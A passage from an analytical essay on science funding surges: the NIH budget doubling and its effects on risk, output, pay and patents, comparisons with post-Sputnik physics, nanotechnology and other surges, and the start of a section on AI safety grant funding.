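*A thirty-year trend of increasing clinical orientation* describes a shift towards clinical research, along with large changes in the types of grant offered. The NIH's use of R01s in its calls for proposals levelled off in 1995, while the number of calls for other types grew more than twentyfold and peaked in 2007. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*, a commentary, treats the growing focus on medical applications as part of a move towards safer projects. But clinical research can be risky too, and a focus on applications may reflect what Congress and patients want.

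The Stanford brief also takes the rising age of grant holders as a sign of caution, because younger scientists are more likely to try new ideas. But grant holders had been getting older since long before the doubling.

Novelty may also be a poor measure of risk. In the renewal data, novel work was more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion, but researchers could test it fairly simply by looking for the bacteria in patients. An agency can therefore fund many new ideas and still avoid projects that are likely to fail. Citations are an imperfect measure of risk too, because the least successful projects may never produce a paper to cite.

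### Did the doubling make risk cheaper?

Applicants' odds of funding barely changed during the NIH doubling, so for most of them a bold proposal was no safer in 2002 than in 1998. One could reasonably have expected the extra money to encourage risk while it lasted, because panels could have funded their usual proposals and still had room for unusual ones.

Scientists who won grants had more freedom because the average grant grew faster than research costs. Some may have used the extra money for side projects that a panel would have rejected. None of these studies shows how often that happened.

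The NIH also set up programmes for risky research, including the Pioneer Award, the New Innovator Award and the Transformative R01. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that these programmes made 106 awards in 2021, worth $329 million over five years. That equalled 1.4% of the number of R01 and similar grants that year and 1.8% of their funding. Programmes this small can support some unusual projects but cannot do much to change the incentives of the thousands of scientists who depend on ordinary grants.

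Scarcity probably makes funders and applicants somewhat more cautious. The budget-cut experiment, the scoring rules and many scientists' accounts support this, but the stable renewal penalty suggests the effect on reviewers was modest. The case that the surge itself led to safer projects is weaker and mostly indirect. The doubling contributed to the later scarcity by increasing the number of people who needed grants. A surge that did not leave applicants with worse odds afterwards would give little reason to expect more caution than peer review already produces.

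## Did the extra money produce more science?

The NIH's extra money very probably produced useful research, although the number of American biomedical papers did not jump when the budget doubled. Hardly anyone has tested whether the same money would have achieved more if it had arrived more slowly.

### Counting papers

In *Is the NIH budget saturated?* (2007), the physiologist Frederick Sachs looked for the extra papers that the doubling should have produced. He counted the papers with the keyword "biology" that American laboratories published each year and compared them with papers from the rest of the world, where research budgets had not doubled. American output rose without an upward jump, and output elsewhere rose too. He got similar results with "neuron", "RNA", "DNA" and "disease". American output also kept up after 2003, when the budget stopped growing. Sachs wrote that the money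 had left "no clear scientific record".

Other counts are consistent with this. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the biological and medical sciences did not increase their share of American scientific papers between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the country's basic research budget grew. *An analysis of the abstracts presented at the annual meetings* (2007) found that attendance at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting grew more slowly while the NIH budget was doubling. But attendance is a weak measure of research, and the paper suggests several other explanations for the slower growth, including the number of hotel rooms in the host cities.

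Sachs's own figures are consistent with a small effect. American papers with the keyword "neuron" grew by 2.9% a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2005. By 2005, the faster rate meant about 4% more papers a year than the slower rate would have produced. But the database he used also grew, from 4,500 journals in 1994 to 6,500 in 2006, so the extra 4% may have nothing to do with the NIH.

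He was also looking for too large an effect. He asked whether American research had become twice as good, but the NIH did not buy twice as much of it. Freeman and Van Reenen's appendix gives the agency's research grants, new and continuing together:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on research grants ($ billion) | 9.8 | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| Number of grants | 33,703 | 46,081 | 47,181 |
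| Average grant | $291,000 | $401,000 | $433,000 |

Spending rose by 88% during the doubling, but research costs rose by about 20% and the average grant grew by about 15% on top of that, so the number of grants rose by 37%. If each grant had produced as many papers as before, NIH-funded papers would eventually have risen by 37%, and American biomedical papers by less, because the NIH doesn't fund all of them. The number of grants then held steady until 2007, so there was little reason for output to fall when the budget levelled off.

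The larger grants may each have produced more papers. *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* puts the average cost of a project grant at about $530,000 in 1998 and $610,000 in 2003, in 2021 prices. It attributes such changes mostly to the mix of grants, meaning that the NIH was funding more of the expensive kinds of project rather than paying more for the same kind.

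Sachs also dismissed an NIH institute director's suggestion that the papers were still to come. He replied that the delay would have to exceed ten years, whereas NIH grants last only three to five. But his "neuron" counts ended in 2005, when many grants awarded in 2003 were still running. *Provenance and Funding of Extremely Cited Biomedical Articles* (2025) cites a study that followed NIH grants for 20 years and found an average of eight publications per grant.

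The same paper counts the items in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, that list NIH funding. There were about 126,000 in 2003–04, 271,000 in 2013–14 and 253,000 in 2023–24. The count more than doubled while the NIH budget was mostly losing value, then fell slightly while the budget was mostly gaining. A lag of about ten years would produce this pattern, but so would changes in how carefully authors report their funders.

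Simple counts can't show whether the extra money produced more science, because we don't know what would have happened on a smaller budget. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge this, and also that the counts don't account for quality. They report that most scientists believed the doubling had greatly increased the rate of discovery, but those scientists had received the money.

### Scientists who just missed a grant

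Researchers can estimate what would have happened without a grant by comparing scientists whose applications scored just well enough to win with those who narrowly missed, because the two groups should be nearly identical apart from the grant. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this for NIH applicants between 1980 and 2000. According to Freeman and Van Reenen's summary of the results, winning a grant had only a small effect on a scientist's research output, though the effect was larger for younger scientists.

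This comparison understates what the whole budget achieves, because scientists who narrowly miss an NIH grant often find other money. Suppose a grant lets a laboratory publish ten extra papers, but four in five of the losers find an equally good grant elsewhere. The winners will then publish, on average, only two more papers than the losers. An agency can use that difference to predict what happens if it rejects one more applicant, but Congress can't use it to predict the effect of a large cut, because other funders could not replace thousands of NIH grants if they were all withdrawn at once. The NIH paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008, according to *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019). Foundations, other federal agencies, and state and local governments together paid for about 14%, and companies paid for the rest.

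When a losing applicant finds another grant, that money no longer goes to someone else's project, and the comparison ignores this loss. It also leaves out the effects of a grant on people other than the applicant. Sattari and colleagues used university records to show that federal grants help researchers publish even when the grants don't pay them directly.

Success rates barely changed during the doubling, so the NIH was funding about the same share of a larger pool of applications. Most of the extra money did not go to proposals that would previously have fallen just below the line. This makes Jacob and Lefgren's comparison with near-misses a less reliable guide to the doubling. How much the money added depends on whether the extra applications were as good as the old ones, which their comparison cannot show.

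### Did the money go into higher pay?

Extra funding buys less research if it makes researchers more expensive. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most research spending goes to pay, and that higher pay increases the number of scientists only slightly. Using wage survey data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often work on defence. Postrel noted in a column that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get these rises.

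Suppose a research budget goes entirely on pay, and a 1% rise in pay increases the number of scientists by ε%. For a small increase in the budget, the share that ends up as higher pay is:

1 / (1 + ε)

If ε is 0.5, two-thirds of the new money raises existing scientists' pay and only a third pays for more scientists. If ε is 4, only a fifth goes to higher pay. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the benefits of government research spending may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that appears to produce $150 million worth of research produces only $100 million to $115 million. Companies without government money also have to match the higher salaries, so they can afford less research.

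Freeman and Van Reenen thought this problem would be smaller during the doubling. When the United States expanded research after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, it relied mainly on American scientists, and salaries rose sharply. By 2000 laboratories could recruit worldwide, and foreign-born postdocs did fill many of the new positions. Higher pay can also draw more talented people into science in the long run, so the money spent on raises is not all lost.

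Price data also suggest that the doubling did not push up scientists' pay a great deal. If it had, research costs should have risen much faster than other prices. The budget's real growth was 76% measured by consumer prices and 66% measured by research costs, which implies that research became about 6% more expensive relative to consumer goods over the five years. The doubling probably did not cause all of that 6%, because research costs also rose faster than prices in the wider economy before the gap closed in 2012, including in years when the NIH budget was losing value.

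The study of grant costs offers another reason for the gap, Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time as it did in 1826, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries that have become more productive, so concerts become relatively expensive. Research also depends heavily on skilled people's time. The gap closed after the government lowered the maximum salary that NIH grants would cover, which suggests that pay was driving costs. But because of such limits, the index could miss pay rises that universities funded themselves.

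Higher pay therefore seems to have absorbed a fairly small part of the doubling, much less than Goolsbee's estimate would suggest. His evidence came largely from defence research, where employers often cannot hire foreigners. His estimate would apply better to fields that need people with scarce skills and cannot recruit them from abroad.

### Patents from lucky research areas

Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat studied how NIH money affects what companies invent. Simply comparing areas that got more money with areas that got less would be misleading, because the NIH may put more money into areas that are already promising. They relied instead on how the NIH selects proposals. Each NIH institute combines the rankings from many specialist review panels into one list and funds proposals from the top until its money runs out, so whether a proposal close to the cutoff gets funded is largely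 luck.

They defined a research area as the proposals that one panel reviewed for one institute in one year, such as cell signalling research for the National Cancer Institute. They then took the 25 proposals on either side of each institute's funding cutoff. Half of these proposals were funded, so an area with six of them would be expected to get three grants. An area that got four had a windfall of one grant, worth $1.6 million on average. They asked whether areas with windfalls later led to more patents.

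To find out, the four economists linked grants to the papers that acknowledged them, and those papers to the patents that cited them. They also counted patents that cited similar papers that had no NIH support, because NIH research might replace research that companies would have done anyway. In that case, patents citing NIH work would increase while the total number of patents stayed the same.

Azoulay and colleagues estimate that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.7 more company patents in total, or about one for every two or three grants. That total is slightly higher than the 2.3 extra patents that directly cite NIH-funded papers, so they found no sign that public research was displacing private research overall. At least half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. A study that looked only at cancer patents would therefore miss much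 of the benefit of cancer research.

The windfalls appear to have been due to luck. A windfall in one year did not predict an area's funding in the year before or after, and among funded proposals near the cutoff, those with better ranks did not lead to more papers or patents. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3 patents. A second method, which compares changes in funding across areas without relying on windfalls, gives a more precise estimate of 3.6, but is more likely to be biased by the NIH's tendency to fund promising areas. Because the two methods broadly agree, the effect is fairly likely to be positive and about this size.

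Few patents lead to treatments. An extra $10 million of NIH money produces only about 0.08 patents on drugs that have reached late-stage trials or approval, which is roughly one per $130 million. Azoulay and colleagues also combined their main result with an earlier estimate that the stock market values a biomedical patent at $11.2 million. This implies that $10 million of NIH money adds about $30 million to the value of companies, which they consider an upper bound. That figure excludes any benefit to patients beyond what companies can charge for.

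These patents also take a long time to appear. Only about 20% of the grants the NIH awarded between 1980 and 1985 had contributed to a patent ten years later. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was on track to reach almost 40%. Critics who were starting to judge the doubling by its practical results in 2007 would have missed most of them.

### Drugs and a 40% smaller NIH

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Azoulay, Li, Sampat and the economist Matt Clancy examined which drugs had depended on grants that a smaller NIH would not have made. They imagined a 40% cut, which is about what it would take to undo the budget's 66% growth during the doubling.

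Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study that used peer review scores from 1980 to 2007 to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants the NIH made. The study assumed that a smaller agency would have rejected those grants. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) describes the other half of the study, which traced the patents on 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023.

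MIT News reported that more than half of the drugs had a connection to research that the cut would probably have eliminated. In the study, 59% of the drugs had patents citing NIH-funded research, and 51% had patents citing research from the lowest-ranked grants. Direct connections were much rarer. Only 7% of the drugs had a patent that acknowledged NIH support, and 2.5% had one that acknowledged a grant from the bottom 40%.

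The 51% figure does not show that half of these drugs depended on low-ranked grants. Biomedical patents cite 14 papers on average, and the study counts a drug if its patents cite even one paper from a low-ranked grant. Suppose the patents on a drug cite five NIH-funded papers, each with a 40% chance of coming from the bottom 40% of grants. The chance that at least one does is 92%, even if none of the five was essential. Sampat wrote in 2023 that researchers needed to know how crucial the cited papers were before predicting what a larger NIH would do for drug development.

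The 2.5% figure probably understates dependence on public research, because such research often helps companies even when their inventors haven't received a grant. Both figures also leave out vaccines, biological drugs and medical devices. The study does show that low-ranked grants were not useless, since few drug patents would have cited them if most had been worthless. However, Li and Agha found in 2015 that, across all funded grants, those with better review scores tended to produce better results, so a 40% cut would probably have reduced the benefits by less than 40%.

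### Did the speed make the money less productive?

These studies are good evidence that NIH money pays for useful research, but none of them can show whether money added quickly is worth less. The patent study compares research areas within the same year, so it would miss a problem that affected all areas together, such as every laboratory in the country struggling to hire and train people in 2001. A windfall is also a single extra grant to a laboratory that has already written its proposal, which is much easier to use well than a doubled budget. The drug study removes the same share of grants throughout 27 years, so it does not test whether pace matters.

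Freeman and Van Reenen argue that the NIH would have gotten more science by spreading the increase over a longer period. They base this on the general costs of rapid expansion and on the fact that the number of papers did not jump, and they claim only that the data are consistent with it. The data are also consistent with a long delay between grants and papers, or with extra NIH money producing few papers however quickly it is spent.

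There are some reasons to expect a loss. The number of trained researchers can't change much within a year or two, and *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) suggests that this could quickly become a limit. In its model, which has a fixed workforce, the total budget grows by just 15% when the only limit on it is researchers' own willingness to raise money. The paper cautions against taking this result too seriously, but the NIH budget grew by about 22% in real terms in the first two years of the doubling. Immigration eased the shortage of people, and papers per postdoc held up, so any loss does not seem to have come from less productive junior staff.

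Some of the money may also have gone to laboratories that already had plenty. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013) found that differences in grant funding explained at most 28% of the variation in Canadian researchers' scientific impact. It also cites Berg's finding that the productivity of NIH-funded researchers levelled off above about $700,000 a year. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* uses two NIH studies of the return on each additional dollar to argue for spreading grants more evenly. If returns diminish this way, the NIH lost some output by making its average grant larger instead of funding more laboratories. But it could have made the same choice during a ten-year doubling, so the loss would come from how it divided the money rather than how fast its budget grew.

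A better test would compare the grants awarded between 1999 and 2003 with those awarded just before, counting the papers and patents per dollar after the same number of years. It would also compare NIH institutes whose budgets grew at different rates, to separate the effect of rapid growth from other changes over time. The records that Azoulay and colleagues collected cover the right years and could probably support such a study. Until someone does one, a drop in output per dollar of a few per cent and a drop of a quarter both remain plausible.

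## Did funding surges in other fields end the same way?

Other funding surges have ended differently. American physics crashed around 1970, much harder than biomedicine did after 2003. Nanotechnology never crashed, but critics say much of its money went to existing research under a new name. Comparing these cases helps separate the problems caused by fast growth from those caused by a sudden stop.

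### Physics before and after Sputnik

American physics was already growing quickly when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. In a lecture, Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, cites Paul Forman's finding that funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from just before the Second World War. By 1954, 98% of that funding came from military agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear weapons. Physicists depended on these agencies at least as heavily as biomedical scientists later depended on the NIH.

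Federal funding for civilian research grew much faster after Sputnik than the NIH budget did during its doubling. Excluding space, federal spending on civilian research and development grew 4.6-fold in real terms between 1957 and 1967, while defence research grew 3.2-fold, according to Laird (2020), in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems*. Civilian research spending therefore more than doubled every five years, on average, whereas the NIH budget rose by 66% in real terms during its five-year doubling.

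Some of the new money went directly to students. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within a year of Sputnik's launch (Kaiser 2012, *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*). The act provided about $1 billion for education and paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships in its first four years, or about 1,750 a year. American universities were then awarding only 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

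Supporters of the act relied on a misleading statistic. Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, had found that the Soviet Union produced two to three times as many graduates a year as the United States in engineering, agriculture and health combined. That ratio left out science and mathematics and included large numbers of Soviet correspondence students. Counting science, mathematics and engineering instead reduced the Soviet lead by a factor of ten, and in physics the United States was ahead by two to one. DeWitt had printed these figures and many warnings about them, but officials and journalists repeated only the ratio. The physicist Hans Bethe used it in radio addresses, although his handwritten notes on the scripts show that he didn't know where it came from.

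The number of new American physics PhDs doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, whereas at the pace of the 1930s it would have taken 18 years to double. It grew rapidly again after Sputnik, and the number of universities awarding physics PhDs rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. In Britain, physics PhDs grew no faster than PhDs in other subjects during the decade after Sputnik. New discoveries in physics would have attracted students in both countries, so American policy probably explains most of the difference.

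### Twenty applicants for every job

Until the mid-1960s, more employers than job seekers registered with the American Institute of Physics's placement service. By 1968 there were nearly four job seekers for every post, and in 1971 there were 1,053 job seekers for 53 posts. These figures cover only one service, and many physicists must have found work without it, but the reversal was fast.

Physics suffered several setbacks at once. Defense Department auditors concluded that open-ended university research had been a poor investment for the military. Students protested against the Pentagon's presence on campus during the Vietnam War. The government stopped exempting undergraduates from the draft in 1967 and graduate students two years later. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy then led to cuts in defence and education spending.

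The number of new physics PhDs peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47% by 1980. Across all subjects the number fell by only 8%, although it fell by 42% in mathematics and 39% in history. History had received little of the money intended for defence, but it had grown along with the universities. At one meeting of the American Historical Association in the early 1970s, 2,481 applicants competed for 188 jobs.

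Few physicists had expected this. In *Physics manpower*, Alpher, Fiske and Porter describe a generation used to "automatic careers", whose main difficulty had been choosing between attractive jobs. Gruner recalled in *Why There Is a Job Shortage* (1970) that everyone had believed the demand for PhD scientists was inexhaustible. Advocates of research spending had often argued that it was needed to train graduate students, whether or not anyone urgently needed the results, but that argument works only while employers want to hire those students.

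Many of the new physicists left the field. Grodzins's *Where Have All the Physicists Gone?* found that about as many people with PhDs were working in physics in 1973 as in 1968. American universities awarded over 1,500 physics PhDs in 1968, and the number was still rising, according to a history published by Optica, the optics society. That makes more than 7,000 new physicists over five years, yet the total barely changed. Some replaced people who had retired, while others took jobs outside physics or displaced older colleagues. The National Academies later described an ageing faculty, fewer physicists regularly doing basic research, and a steady flow of PhDs into related areas of science and engineering.

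Biomedical PhDs also mostly found other work. But while the number of new physics PhDs fell by almost half within nine years of the peak, the number of new life-science PhDs was still increasing nine years after the NIH doubling ended. The cuts in physics were probably deep enough to remove the money that supported students. The NIH budget lost only about a tenth of its purchasing power in the first four years after the doubling, so a biomedical laboratory with a smaller grant could still afford a graduate student.

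### Freeman's cycle

The economist Richard Freeman, who later wrote about the NIH doubling with Van Reenen, studied the physics boom while it was collapsing. *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (Freeman, 1975) examined how physicists' pay and the supply of new physicists responded to each other. The theory behind such work is often called the cobweb model, after the pattern it makes on a graph of pay against the number of workers.

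The cycle begins when demand for physicists rises and employers have to pay more. Students see the high salaries and enter graduate school, but they take about six years to finish. When they graduate, there are more physicists than employers want at the old salary, so pay falls. The next group of students sees the low pay and chooses another field, which causes a shortage six years later.

A simple version shows what determines the size of the swings. Let w(t) be the percentage by which pay in year t is above its long-run level, and k the number of years it takes to train. If a 1% rise in pay attracts s% more students, the number of graduates in year t is above normal by:

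n(t) = s × w(t−k)

Suppose also that employers hire d% more people when pay falls by 1%. To find jobs for the extra graduates, pay must change by −n(t)/d, which gives:

w(t) = −(s/d) × w(t−k)

If s is smaller than d, each swing is smaller than the last and the market settles down, but if s is larger, the swings grow. Suppose s is 0.8 and d is 1. Pay that is 10% above normal today leads to 8% more graduates than normal in six years, and their pay is then 8% below normal. Six years after that, there are 6.4% fewer graduates than normal, and pay is 6.4% above normal.

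*The Flow of New Doctorates* (Ehrenberg, 1992) reports Freeman's estimates for physics between 1956 and 1972. A 1% rise in physicists' pay was associated with about 0.8% more new PhDs, and a 1% rise in pay in competing professions with about 1% fewer people entering graduate school in physics. Ehrenberg considers such estimates tentative because every study of this kind left out most of the factors that might affect students' choices, such as debt and the time it takes to finish a degree.

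Pay alone cannot explain the collapse in physics. Ehrenberg reports that the average American academic's salary fell 21% in real terms between 1970 and 1980. If physicists' pay fell by the same amount, Freeman's estimate implies about 17% fewer new PhDs, little more than a third of the actual drop. The shortage of jobs, the loss of fellowships and the draft presumably account for much of the rest. Students may care more about whether they can find a research job than about what it pays.

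Kaiser also doubts that the cobweb model is the right explanation, and points out that neither it nor its more elaborate versions have accurately forecast the supply of scientists and engineers. He compares the physics boom to a speculative bubble, in which rising prices attract attention and attention raises prices further. Exaggerated reports of Soviet training led to new money, which brought in students and made physics look still more important. In this account, physicists, journalists and Congress were at fault as well as the students, because they all failed to verify a number that was easy to check.

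Students may also anticipate demand better than the simplest cobweb model assumes. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that a model in which students try to forecast demand fits the American data for engineers reasonably well. The National Academies add that immigration can shorten the cycle, because employers can bring in trained engineers within about a year instead of waiting for students to graduate. But immigration makes a cycle milder only if the number of arrivals falls when demand does.

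Official forecasts have often made matters worse. From 1986 the National Science Foundation warned that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010, using projections that ignored demand. The warning, a new rise in defence spending and fear of Japanese competition helped bring physics enrolments almost back to their late-1960s peak. The Cold War then ended, and by 2002 the number of new physics PhDs was 26% below its 1990s high. Ehrenberg mentions that a National Research Council committee made a similar forecast for biomedicine in 1990, predicting a substantial shortage of PhDs by 2000. By 1998 another of the council's committees was reporting a surplus.

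### How crowding changed physics

Rapid growth also affected how physicists taught and perhaps what they chose to study. Kaiser tested this by examining courses in quantum mechanics. Before the war, American teachers expected students to discuss what the theory meant, including why it predicts only probabilities. After the war, most courses concentrated on calculation, although physicists had not settled these questions.

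Graduate students at Caltech kept shared notebooks from 1929 to 1969 of the questions examiners had asked them. In the 1930s, examiners wanted interpretation as well as calculation. By the early 1950s, students who had prepared from the older entries complained that their work on paradoxes had been useless.

Kaiser then matched lecture notes from the 1950s with class sizes. Notes from classes three times as large had roughly a fifth as many pages on interpretation. He and his assistants also went through about 6,000 homework problems in graduate textbooks from the three decades after the war. About 10% of the problems required a written discussion during the boom, and the share reached almost half soon after the crash. Stanford's physics department, which had grown to nearly 50 new students a year, used a true-or-false qualifying exam for almost twenty years. When enrolment fell by more than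 half, the department changed 40% of the exam to essay questions.

Class size is a plausible explanation, because an essay takes much longer to mark than a calculation. Kaiser also looked for signs that physicists had picked up a practical style in wartime laboratories, but several leading veterans of the wartime projects went back to teaching in the older way. He looked as well for signs that industrial employers wanted the practical style, but the type of course students took did not predict where they later worked. The textbook evidence is weaker, because attitudes on campus changed in many ways around 1970.

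The effect on research is harder to establish, but one case at Berkeley offers some evidence. In the 1950s the department denied tenure to Roland Good, a productive researcher and effective teacher interested in the foundations of quantum theory. The department objected in its reports that his work didn't produce enough manageable problems for PhD students. It had so many students to supervise that it wanted topics it could divide into dissertations.

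Physicists were under pressure to work on routine problems even when money was plentiful, because there were so many students to keep busy. This suggests a cause of cautious research that is mostly missing from the arguments about the NIH, in which biomedical scientists say they avoid risky projects because money is scarce.

Physicists also found it harder to follow their own field. The *Physical Review*, their main American journal, published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. For years leading physicists resisted dividing it because they feared the discipline would break into specialties. The editors split it into four journals in 1970, the year submissions stopped growing. Some specialisation would have happened anyway as knowledge accumulated, but the boom left physicists little time to find another solution.

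### Nanotechnology and its founding question

Nanotechnology usually means work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, but used it much more specifically, for a proposal that tiny machines could build products by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly chosen positions. This idea is now generally called molecular manufacturing.

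President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Federal agencies reported spending $270 million on nanotechnology that year and about $1.9 billion in 2010. The total then fell to about $1.5 billion by 2015. This decline was much slower than the earlier loss of jobs and students in physics, probably partly because the initiative mainly supported chemists, physicists and materials scientists, who could go back to other funders in their original fields.

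Some of the growth was existing work relabelled as nanotechnology. The initiative had no central fund. Its budget was the sum of whatever the agencies classified as nanotechnology, and a definition based on size could cover a good deal of ordinary chemistry and electronics. David Berube, who studies science communication, argued in *Nano-Hype* (2006) that much of what people sold as nanotechnology was really materials science.

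The clearest evidence of relabelling comes from research on safety. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked 119 projects that agencies had listed as research on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology in 2006. It found that 22 were not mainly about those risks, and many of these were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards. The projects were only a small part of the federal nanotechnology initiative, so we can't tell from them how much of its whole budget was relabelled. Relabelled work may still be good research, but it makes a field's growth look larger than it is.

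Drexler's programme received almost none of the money. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading supporter of the initiative, argued that molecular assemblers could not work. He said a machine's "fingers" would be too bulky to control every atom in a reaction, and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that the design did not need such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in cells, already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make. When Congress wrote the initiative into law in 2003, an early version of the bill included a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final version instead included a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them.

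Drexler and his supporters believe that the funding surge pushed aside molecular manufacturing, the idea the field began with. They say its promise helped to win attention and money for nanotechnology, and that established scientists then redefined the word to cover their own work. Those scientists also had reason to distance themselves from Drexler, whose warnings about self-replicating machines frightened the public.

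Funders may instead have left molecular manufacturing out because the case for it was weak. Drexler had published detailed calculations but had no working device, and chemists did not know how to make most of the proposed parts. The physicist Richard Jones argued that rigid machinery would work poorly under the constant jostling and strong surface forces at that scale, and that designs closer to biology were more promising. A funder judging proposals by their chance of success would have had good reason to prefer nanotubes.

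In 2006, the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the manufacturing systems Drexler proposed might become, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Neither Drexler's claim that the approach would work nor Smalley's claim that it was impossible had been established. A small share of the budget could have paid for some of the missing experiments, but the surge may have made such funding less likely by bringing in many established researchers who had other uses for the money.

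### Stimulus grants, biodefence and Alzheimer's disease

The NIH had two years to commit its $10 billion from the 2009 stimulus law. It used part of the money for a new programme of Challenge Grants, which attracted around 20,000 applications and funded only about 4% of them. It also funded proposals that had narrowly missed regular funding. *Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) found that stimulus projects produced fewer papers than regular ones, and with less impact. Lower-ranked proposals and shorter grants would be expected to have that result, so it does not show that haste wasted the money. Everyone knew when the surge would end, but applicants had nowhere else to go, and the agency's overall success rate fell from about 21% in 2010 to 18% in 2011, after the stimulus money had gone.

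Biodefence funding grew even faster. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the NIH's spending on biodefence rose from around $50 million that year to about $1.5 billion in 2003, a large part of the budget increase in the final year of the doubling, and it stayed high for years. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the NIH was favouring rare germs that might become weapons over those that cause most disease. NIH officials replied that the research was useful for other infections too. Dias and colleagues (2010) found that each research paper on anthrax or Ebola cost two to five times as much after 2002 as before. New security rules arrived with the money, so the higher cost can't all be blamed on the speed of the surge.

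Funding for Alzheimer's research has risen for longer. The NIH spent about $630 million on Alzheimer's and related dementias in 2015 and more than $3.5 billion in 2023. Congress added money year after year, which gave universities more time to respond than a two-year programme would have. The NIH also offered supplements to scientists with grants on other subjects if they added a question about Alzheimer's. This brought in trained people quickly but also rewarded loose connections to the disease. It is still hard to say what the money achieved. Lecanemab, one of the first drugs shown to slow the disease, came from a company programme that began well before the surge.

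### Which effects recur?

The table compares these surges with the NIH doubling. Growth rates are yearly averages and, except for the rate after Sputnik, include inflation.

| Surge | Size | Speed | Duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian research after Sputnik, excluding space | 4.6-fold | 16% a year | 10 years | In physics, jobs vanished and new PhDs fell by almost half |
| NIH doubling | 2-fold | 15% a year | 5 years | Slow loss of purchasing power, surplus of trainees, lower success rates |
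| Nanotechnology | 7-fold | 22% a year | 10 years | Gradual decline, some relabelling, founding question left out |
| NIH stimulus | One-off $10 billion | Immediate | 2 years | Lower success rate when the money ended |
| Biodefence | About 30-fold | Mostly within 2 years | Stayed high for years | Complaints of neglected research, costlier papers |
| Alzheimer's | More than 5-fold | 24% a year | At least 8 years | No crash so far, results still unclear |

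Fast growth alone does not predict a bad outcome. Nanotechnology and Alzheimer's research grew faster than the NIH did during its doubling, but neither produced a comparable number of unemployed or underemployed scientists. Both were small enough to draw on people already trained in larger fields. A field that makes up most of its discipline, as biomedicine does in the life sciences, has to train new people or bring them from abroad instead.

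Physics and biomedicine ended up with surpluses of young scientists after research money had paid for large numbers of students and then stopped growing. Competition for grants also worsened after both the doubling and the stimulus. Researchers seem most likely to relabel their work when a funder pays for a topic with vague boundaries. This was less of a problem in physics, where it was clear who had a physics PhD.

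These are only six cases, and they are not a fair sample. People remember the physics crash and the NIH doubling partly because they went badly, and scientists who lose their grants have more reason to write about a surge than those who keep them. Freeman and Van Reenen list several other bursts of federal money, including the War on Cancer and the Apollo programme, but examine only the NIH doubling in detail. Less dramatic increases get little attention. The National Science Foundation's budget grew by 42% between 1989 and 1993, about 9% a year, and hardly anyone cites that increase as a warning or a success. A better sample would include every research budget that grew at or above some chosen rate, whatever happened afterwards.

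Some planned surges never happened. In 2006 President George W. Bush proposed doubling, within ten years, the combined budgets of three agencies that fund the physical sciences, and in 2007 Congress authorised spending on a path that would have doubled them in seven. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Efforts to Double Federal Funding for Physical Sciences* reports that the money grew by 33% between 2006 and 2015, before adjusting for inflation. At that pace the doubling would have taken more than 21 years. A university that had borrowed to build laboratories in anticipation of the doubling would have had to repay the debt without the expected increase in funding.

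## How fast is money for AI safety growing, and who can spend it?

On the best available estimates, grant funding for AI safety will roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, whereas the NIH budget took five years to double. A far larger sum exists only as pledges and shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and its owners have earmarked little of it for AI safety. The field also has few grantmakers, the people who find, judge and oversee grants for a funder.

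### Grants in 2025 and 2026

AI safety work outside companies and governments relies on a few private funders. No official totals exist, so the figures below come from a mid-2026 compilation of public information. The 2025 figures are approximate, and those for 2026 are estimates or plans.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) | Basis for 2026 | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Estimate | 70 |
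| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Estimate, twice the first half-year | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate, from $130 million by mid-year | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Funder's plan | 8 |
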